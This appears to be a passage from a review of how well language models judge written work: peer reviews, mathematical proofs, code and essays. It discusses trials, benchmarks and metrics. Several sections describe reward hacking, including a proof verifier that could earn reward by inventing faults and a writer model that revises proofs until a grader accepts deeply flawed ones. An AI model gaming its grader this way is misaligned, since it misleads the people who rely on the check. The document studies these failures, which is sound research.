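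Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Zou and Thakkar say in their summary for the conference, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, that the feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases, but they don't mention this selection. Reviewers ignored more than four fifths of all suggestions, and the comparison didn't test the quality of those. The revised reviews were probably also longer, and Goldberg and colleagues showed that people prefer longer reviews even when the extra text is useless. Some of the additions were clearly useful, though. One reviewer had objected that a paper's theorems rested on a strong assumption, and after the feedback named two earlier works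 that went beyond it.

Authors wrote 6% more in response to reviews in the feedback group, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that authors could address the concerns better and that both sides were more satisfied. But the trial did not measure satisfaction, and responses might also have been longer because more detailed requests take more work to answer. Before the trial, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2024) had promised in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* to survey authors, reviewers and area chairs, but the paper on the trial reports no survey results.

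The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. Zou and Thakkar see this as consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve discussion rather than argue for or against papers. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 3,850 papers in the control group and 7,700 in the other two, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points.

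### What a revision reveals about the original comment

The trial measured whether reviewers responded to suggestions. Their responses do not show whether the system was right to question a comment, because a reviewer can revise a sound comment or leave a deficient one unchanged.

Two published examples show the difficulty. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The system correctly pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer replaced the question with a new demand for results with Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer criticised a paper for testing its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions for the authors about other tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. This also counts as an adopted suggestion, even though the original criticism may have been sound.

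Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, come closest to an audit of false flags. They surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Of the 51, 27.5% agreed that the system had given them inappropriate feedback. One reviewer had asked for an extra experiment and explained the reason, and the system suggested also asking the authors why they hadn't run it. Others called the suggestions generic or redundant.

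The 27.5% is a share of reviewers, not of suggestions, so it isn't a false-flag rate. The respondents were also unusual, since 57% had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. Their opinions can't settle whether a flag was false, because reviewers have an interest in defending what they wrote. Reviewers who left a comment unchanged didn't necessarily disagree with the flag either, and one respondent gave laziness as the reason.

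Nobody appears to have audited the 69,836 suggestions themselves. An audit would need experts to label a random sample of comments without knowing which ones the system had flagged. The flagged comments would give the system's precision, and the unflagged ones would show how many deficient comments it missed. The system made suggestions on 88% of the reviews it read, although its instructions said that most comments were already clear enough. In ReviewCritique, experts found at least one deficient sentence in 72% of reviews. The difference may mean that the system flagged too many comments, but a comment can be worth improving without being deficient.

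The trial also provides little evidence about factual errors. The system could question a possible misreading only if it was certain and could quote the paper exactly, so it rarely did. Almost half of its suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific about a concern with the paper's methods.

### What a false flag costs

If a judge has precision $p$, it questions this many sound comments for each deficient one it finds:

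$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table applies this to several levels of precision, because the ICLR system's real precision is unknown. The first level is close to the precision of Claude 3 Opus on ReviewCritique, and the second is that of GPT-5.4 on the clear cases in the Nature-family study. The last column shows how many sound comments the ICLR system would have questioned at each level.

| Precision | Sound comments questioned per deficient one found | Sound comments among 69,836 suggestions |
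|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.9 | 58,000 |
| 36% | 1.8 | 44,700 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 34,900 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 17,500 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 7,000 |

Whether 4.9 is too many depends on what happens to the sound comments. When the advice is private, the reviewer reads the suggestion, sees that it is wrong and ignores it. To use invented numbers, suppose that reading a suggestion takes one minute, that reviewers act on one correct suggestion in five, and that each improved comment saves the authors 30 minutes of working out what the reviewer meant. A correct suggestion then saves six minutes on average, so the judge's advice is worth the reviewers' time if at least one suggestion in six is correct, a precision of only 17%.

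Hiding flagged comments requires much higher precision. On an average paper in ReviewCritique, Claude 3 Opus would flag about 18 of the 114 review sentences, three of them correctly. Hiding all 18 would remove 15 of the 107 sound sentences (14%) and leave four of the seven deficient ones, so the share of deficient sentences would fall only from 6% to 4%. If losing a sound comment does three times as much harm as keeping a deficient one, hiding flagged comments is worthwhile only when precision exceeds 75%. Mistakes would also be hard to discover, because nobody who could object would see the hidden comment.

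Telling a meta-reviewer to discount a comment is less drastic, since the comment stays visible. But a meta-reviewer with 10 to 20 papers may not check every flag, and the reviewer may never learn that the comment needs defending, so a sound criticism could lose its influence on the decision without anyone noticing. The risk is smaller if the judge's flag instead includes a request to check the comment and a passage from the paper. A false flag then mainly wastes the time it takes to read the passage.

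Private advice has drawbacks too. A reviewer who trusts the system may weaken a valid criticism. Inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to do this, since they revised more often than experienced ones in Chen and colleagues' survey. Reviewers can also tire of poor suggestions and miss the good ones. One interviewee lost interest after reading a few.

### Conference rules and later deployments

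*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* surveyed the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026. Of the conferences, 51% allowed some use of AI, 21% prohibited it and 27% had no policy. Of the journals, 58% prohibited it. Conferences that allow AI mostly allow it for help with language. The more permissive of two policies in ICML's *LLM Policy*, for example, lets reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

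The closest successor to the ICLR trial is REVAS, a tool that ACL Rolling Review began offering to reviewers in March 2026. It also gives private advice, but reviewers must opt in by pasting in the weaknesses section of their draft. Unlike the ICLR system, it doesn't suggest content for the review. In March it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. In May the organisers extended it to cover 10 of the 17 reviewing habits their guidelines warn against, such as dismissing a method as too simple. They tell reviewers that a flagged review isn't necessarily at fault.

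The tool's website, REVAS, says that it catches assertions the paper doesn't support. But according to ACL Rolling Review, it receives only the text of the review, so it can't compare a comment with the paper. It could flag "the paper overlooks important earlier work" as vague, but it couldn't detect that the authors had trained the X-ray program five times.

ACL Rolling Review reports that reviews improved after the March feedback, but it measured the improvement with REVAS itself. Reviewers who follow a tool's advice will usually score better on that tool, whether or not the advice is good. The organisers acknowledge that they need a wider evaluation and plan to count authors' complaints about reviews. Reviewers also choose whether to use REVAS, so if users write better reviews than non-users, the reason could be that more careful reviewers chose the tool, a problem that ICLR avoided through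 randomisation.

Two other conferences use models alongside reviewers without having them check finished reviews. NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment for 2026 in which reviewers work alone, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which of these conditions produced them. Their assessments could provide the independent evidence of review quality that the ICLR trial largely lacked, although they will not show how well a model judges individual comments. For its 2027 conference, AAAI adds a model-written review without a rating to each paper, and reviewers see this review only after submitting their own. Models also summarise the reviewers' discussions for the committee members who recommend decisions.

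ICLR moved towards enforcement for its 2026 conference. ICLR (2025) announced that very poor reviews with false claims or invented references would violate its code of ethics, and that the reviewers responsible could have their own submissions rejected. The organisers planned to find such reviews with the help of area chairs and software that detects model-written text. In a retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes running two detectors on every review and emailing area chairs about reviews that both had flagged as entirely model-written. Area chairs were to consider this when marking reviews as low quality, and reviewers who repeatedly receive such marks are removed from the reviewing pool.

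Two detectors can still make the same mistakes, and even a correct flag doesn't show that a review is wrong. The area chair has to judge the content, and a warning that a model wrote the review may influence that judgement.

For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to disclose it and also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. Falsehoods generated by a model can still lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own papers. Because these penalties are so severe, an uncorrected false flag would do far more damage than an unnecessary suggestion in the 2025 trial.

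Some commercial tools also go beyond private advice. Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues write in *Can LLMs Uphold Research Integrity?* that editorial teams already use Reviewerly's software, including Peerispect. They suggest that editors could follow up on reviews that demand major revisions without enough support, or give those reviews less weight in scoring. They also acknowledge that models often give confident verdicts that conflict with expert judgement. Peerispect's low accuracy on reviewers' claims may partly reflect doubtful labels, but it does not support using the tool's verdicts to reduce a review's weight.

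## Proofs, code and essays: grading other written arguments

Researchers who test judges of review statements often can't tell whether a low score comes from the model's mistakes or from errors in the reference labels. Some other kinds of writing allow firmer checks. Once someone has translated a mathematical proof into a formal language, a computer can verify every step. Running code may expose a bug but usually can't prove there are none. An essay grade can only be checked against other readers' grades.

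Translating research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years. Most proofs therefore stay in prose, and a person or a language model has to read them.

### A second checker for proof grades

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades to train another model to write proofs. The grading model, called the verifier, lists the faults it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

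Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs of competition problems, and the verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high reward. The first version of the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required form and 0 otherwise.

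This formula doesn't include the faults that the verifier lists. Suppose a proof assumes in its third line what it is supposed to prove, and an expert gives it a 0. A verifier that points out the circular step and gives a 0 earns the full reward. So does one that gives a 0 because of an imaginary error in the seventh line. A verifier that has learned to recognise bad proofs by their clumsy style could list any faults and still earn the full reward. Inventing serious faults works only for flawed proofs, because the right score for a sound proof is 1, which means that it has no serious faults.

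Shao and colleagues closed the gap with a second model, the meta-verifier. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses for whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and the second model learned to predict these ratings. Its rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table shows the effect on the circular proof, assuming that the second model makes no mistakes.

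| Verifier's answer | Score given | Original reward | Reward with second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the circular step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so comparing only those scores with expert scores would not have revealed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier rated the quality of the analyses, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the verifier learning what raises those ratings, rather than from better analyses. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would be better evidence.

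In the last two rounds of training, the two models also replaced the human experts who had labelled new proofs. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults it reported were real. A proof with no confirmed faults got a 1. If the verifier missed a fault every time, the flawed proof would therefore have entered the training data labelled as sound. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

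The competition results are stronger evidence that proofs the verifier approves tend to be correct. Experts graded the finished model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Each proof of a fully solved problem had passed 64 separate checks.

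### Model grades and expert grades

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the grades of general-purpose models with those of experts. In total, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for university-level problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
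|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other columns. Gonzalez and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts in strictness, because its pass rate is closest to theirs. But a judge can also match the experts' pass rate if its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer of both than DeepSeek-V3.

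GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on whether a proof should pass about 82% of the time (kappa about 0.56), while a judge that passed every proof would have agreed 68% of the time. This result is much better than the one in the Nature-family study, where a judge that called every criticism correct would have beaten all three models. Still, the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed.

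The errors depended on the field. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. In complex analysis some were too harsh, apparently because they penalised proofs for skipping standard steps that experts accept.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised using advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between the model's scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignores such instructions. This comparison can't establish that, because the experts graded only with the more lenient rubric. A judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly should have agreed with the experts less.

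Models grade better when they are shown what a correct answer looks like. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, choosing each error to match a deduction in the marking scheme. Experts who graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7 had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other. The models' kappa stayed below 0.70 with the marking scheme and a correct solution, and none got above 0.53 without them. A judge of peer reviews always works without them, since nobody writes a marking scheme for a review in advance.

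With such aids, even cheap models can be useful. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a rubric. On 200 proofs, two of them were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at matching human decisions to pass or fail. On the full set of 1,000, 85.5% of the proofs that all three models accepted deserved to pass. A majority vote found 91.2% of the good proofs.

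### Dividing a proof, and dividing the work

ReviewScore breaks a criticism into premises, and a similar method helps with proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as short modules in ordinary language, each stating its assumptions and conclusion. The model then checked the modules one at a time.

One of their examples shows why this can help. A solution first proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the earlier result as stronger than it was. A checker that sees the two statements side by side is more likely to notice the difference.

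Barkallah and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. In a single run, the method found 66% of them, compared with 54% when GPT-5.5 read the original proof. Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%. The gain is about three errors, so it could be chance, but the method also beat direct judging on larger sets with weaker models.

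Another approach is to separate finding errors from confirming them, as DeepSeek did in training. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, a system that does this each time it grades a proof. One agent proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and serious. The results below come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), in which Liu counts OSVerify among "our systems". They show the percentage of flawed proofs that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a weak model chosen deliberately.

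| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A score of 0 means the judge could stay within the limit only by passing every proof. The last two sets contain 37 and 35 sound proofs, so the limit allows one wrong rejection in each, and a different verdict on a single proof could change these scores considerably.

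OSVerify's confirming agent also improves other methods. On Hard2Verify, the method of Barkallah and colleagues rejected none of the flawed proofs when it had to accept every sound one. With the confirming agent checking its objections, it rejected 92.6% of them under the same requirement. The method's original objections had evidently identified many real errors, along with false alarms that the agent could remove.

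Liu also describes uses of OSVerify with stronger models. It found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central mathematical problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a draft proof after twelve rounds of checks by other models had found none. These cases don't show how many of its objections to research papers are false alarms.

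### What a formal proof settles

Lean is a formal language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in Lean, and style or confident wording doesn't affect the result. However, as *Magenta* (2026) points out, the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, and language models are only fairly good at this. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judging whether the two matched was right 84.5% of the time. It did worse on 143 harder, graduate-level statements, where it flagged 78 as unfaithful and only 40 of those flags were right.

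A bad translation can also make a correct proof fail. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates people's written proofs into Lean and reports whether they hold. In user studies, the system seldom accepted a wrong or incomplete proof, but it reported faults in 15 of the 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct.

People can disagree about how good a proof is even after the kernel has accepted it. Contributions to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, have to compile, but reviewers often send them back to be made shorter or clearer. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) asked six models to rate the original and accepted versions of 218 contributions. The models rated the accepted version higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

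### CriticGPT: finding more bugs and inventing more

In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code written by ChatGPT. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments with it measured a problem that every judge of this kind has.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that the researchers would know which bugs a good review should mention. The programmers described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to choose bugs that an existing model missed at least once in three attempts. The programmers then rated several critiques of the code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

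One published example contains a bug that ChatGPT made on its own. The program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir-old" would also have passed. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer method.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more inserted bugs than the programmers did, even though the programmers spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

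The models also invented far more bugs than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by having the model generate 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the predicted quality rating, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A higher $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which find more bugs but also report more that don't exist. The best value depends on how much harm a false alarm does, so the formula can't determine it.

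People working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between comprehensiveness and invented bugs. They began with its critique and often deleted comments, but rarely added any. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those people wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT examine answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique gave the answer a much lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The gap doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some raters may also have been persuaded by a plausible but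 wrong critique.

The code in these tests was short, and the inserted bugs differed from natural ones. Later work on mathematical code suggests that judging is still hard when the code is meant to support an argument. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, collected proofs of number-theory formulas, most of which came with code. Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, rated the proofs and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

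| Measure | Proofs, models alone | Proofs, with extra checks | Code, models alone | Code, with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Always giving the most common verdict | 39.4% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The models alone did worse on code than on prose, although code is easier to check by machine. They were mostly too lenient. A script can run without errors and still verify only part of a proof, so a judge has to work out what the script leaves unchecked.

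The extra checks included running the code and comparing a summary of it with a summary of the proof. They raised agreement on code but not on proofs, and they cut the share of verdicts that wrongly called code correct from 23.6% to 11.7%. The human reviewers had used summaries of the same kind, and sometimes an AI coding agent, so some of the higher agreement on code may come from shared information.

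### Essays: agreeing with graders who reward length

Essays can't be tested by running them, as code can, so researchers evaluate model graders by comparing their grades with those of human graders. This is a reasonable test of whether a model could replace those graders, but a weak test of whether its grades are right.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word count on ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays with one overall score each. Length alone can therefore account for about half of the variation in the scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). A program that only counted words would correlate with the human graders about as well as GPT-5.2 Pro did with mathematicians in the experiment by Gonzalez and colleagues (0.69).

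Some language models do worse than such a program. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), grading essays by length alone scored 0.523 for agreement with human graders, higher than any set-up with the very small models tested.

A model can also agree less with human graders because it pays less attention to length. The model that *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* examined on ASAP 2.0 was less sensitive to length than the graders were. Partial correlation measures how well two sets of scores agree once the effect of length has been removed from both:

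$$r_{mh \cdot l} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{ml}\,r_{hl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ml}^2)(1-r_{hl}^2)}}$$

The letters stand for the model ($m$), the human graders ($h$) and length ($l$). In an invented example, human scores have a correlation of 0.71 with length, as they do on ASAP 2.0. Model A's scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores and 0.80 with length, which gives a partial correlation of 0.43. For model B, the two correlations are 0.65 and 0.30, which gives a partial correlation of 0.65. Model A's scores have the higher ordinary correlation with the human scores, but model B's agree much better with them on essays of similar length.

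Controlling for length with partial correlation can remove too much, because longer essays may deserve higher scores. Three good reasons take more words than one. Researchers can separate useful from useless length by padding an essay without adding content, as Goldberg and colleagues did with peer reviews. Length also matters less in some collections, and another correlation between human scores and length in the same work was only 0.18.

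Fluent style causes the same problem in everyday arguments. Suppose two residents oppose closing a street to cars. One writes a page of polished sentences about tradition and community. The other writes, "Ambulances use this street to reach the hospital, and the detour takes six minutes." If human graders prefer the polished page, a model trained on their grades will prefer it too, and the model and the graders will agree on the weaker argument.

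*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that automated systems outperformed human raters on every measure when grading essays for a French language certificate. Human scores were the standard, so a system could outperform the raters by learning what they have in common and avoiding their individual quirks, but it couldn't correct a preference that all of them shared.

On essays where the raters agreed less, the systems still relied on linguistic features, while the human raters seemed to use other information as well. Biases also appeared that were absent where raters agreed. Relying on linguistic features makes sense in a language exam, which tests them among other things, but it is a poor way to judge whether an argument is sound.

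High agreement in one setting may not carry over to another. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

### Experts who disagree for good reason

Two experts can disagree about a proof without either being mistaken. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives the example of a proof that assumes, without saying so, that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in the field take this for granted, but a stricter reader could call the omission a gap. Whether it is one depends on whom the proof is for.

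The work covers 21 proofs, ten of them invalid. An ordinary model judge caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. A stricter agent that checked every step failed to confirm three of the 11 valid ones, which unstated conventions help explain.

Datasets often omit such disagreements. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 solutions, left out all those by one error-prone system, and then kept only the 16 on which every referee agreed. Gonzalez and colleagues instead had a third expert settle disputes. Both methods produce a single label, but a second opinion would be most useful for the disputed cases, which were also common among the scientists in the Nature-family study. The French study preserved information about disagreement by reporting results separately for essays with strong and weak agreement.

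### Models that favour their own output

Gonzalez and colleagues found that model judges had almost no preference for proofs written by models of their own family. After allowing for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, they found that judges scored proofs from their own family between 0.014 points lower and 0.033 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models wrote all the proofs, so the test could detect a preference for one model family over another, but not for model-written work over human work. The result may also apply only to proofs, which have a more definite standard of correctness than most writing.

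The way a model checks its own work can still make it too generous. Shao and colleagues found that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The eleven preprints from OpenAI provide similar evidence. OpenAI's internal model had overlooked their mistakes, but OSVerify found them while running on GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. Because the models differed, the procedure may not explain the whole improvement.

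### Writers who adapt to the grader

A grader's accuracy on existing texts can overstate its accuracy once writers know what it rewards. Suppose a model grader wrongly passes 10% of flawed proofs. If a writer keeps submitting new flawed drafts, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

A program that revises a proof until the grader accepts it will do the same, even if no one intends it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes cases in which a model kept revising a proof in response to a grader until the grader accepted a deeply flawed solution almost every time. Repeating the check didn't help, because the grader made the same mistake each time. According to Barkallah and colleagues, the remedy was to check individual claims without the rest of the proof.

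DeepSeek's proof writer had a direct incentive to satisfy its grader. Its reward, for an answer in the right format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_Z$ measures how accurately the writer assessed its own work. A flawed proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the writer describes the flaw accurately, and nothing if the writer claims that the proof is correct. But if both checkers miss the flaw, the proof earns the full reward of 1, the same as a sound one. DeepSeek reduced this risk by retraining the verifier on the writer's new proofs. The experts who graded the competition proofs provided a check that the writer hadn't trained against.

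Students and reviewers can also adapt to the grader. If it rewards length, students have a reason to write more, and comparing its scores with human graders' scores on older essays won't detect the change.

### Reference answers that are wrong

In *ProofPatch*, Lean showed that two formal statements were false when a certain number is zero. The reference labels marked both as faithful to a textbook exercise, so a judge that correctly rejected them would have been scored as wrong.

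Such errors are common even in carefully made tests. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems published by the research group Epoch AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review that led Epoch AI to revise 135 of the 350 problems and remove 12, or 42% in total. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found errors, later confirmed by people, in the problems and official solutions of an international physics olympiad. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found broken evaluations when re-grading.

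Wrong labels distort a judge's measured performance most when faults are rare. Suppose that 93 of 1,000 review sentences are deficient but the experts noticed only 63 of them. A perfect judge would flag all 93 and appear to have a precision of 68%.

Checking the cases where a strong model disagrees with the reference answer is an efficient way to find mistakes in the reference answers, but it misses mistakes that the model shares, and the model gets credit for those. Corrections made this way can also only raise the model's score. To estimate how many shared mistakes remain, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of the cases where the model and the reference agree.
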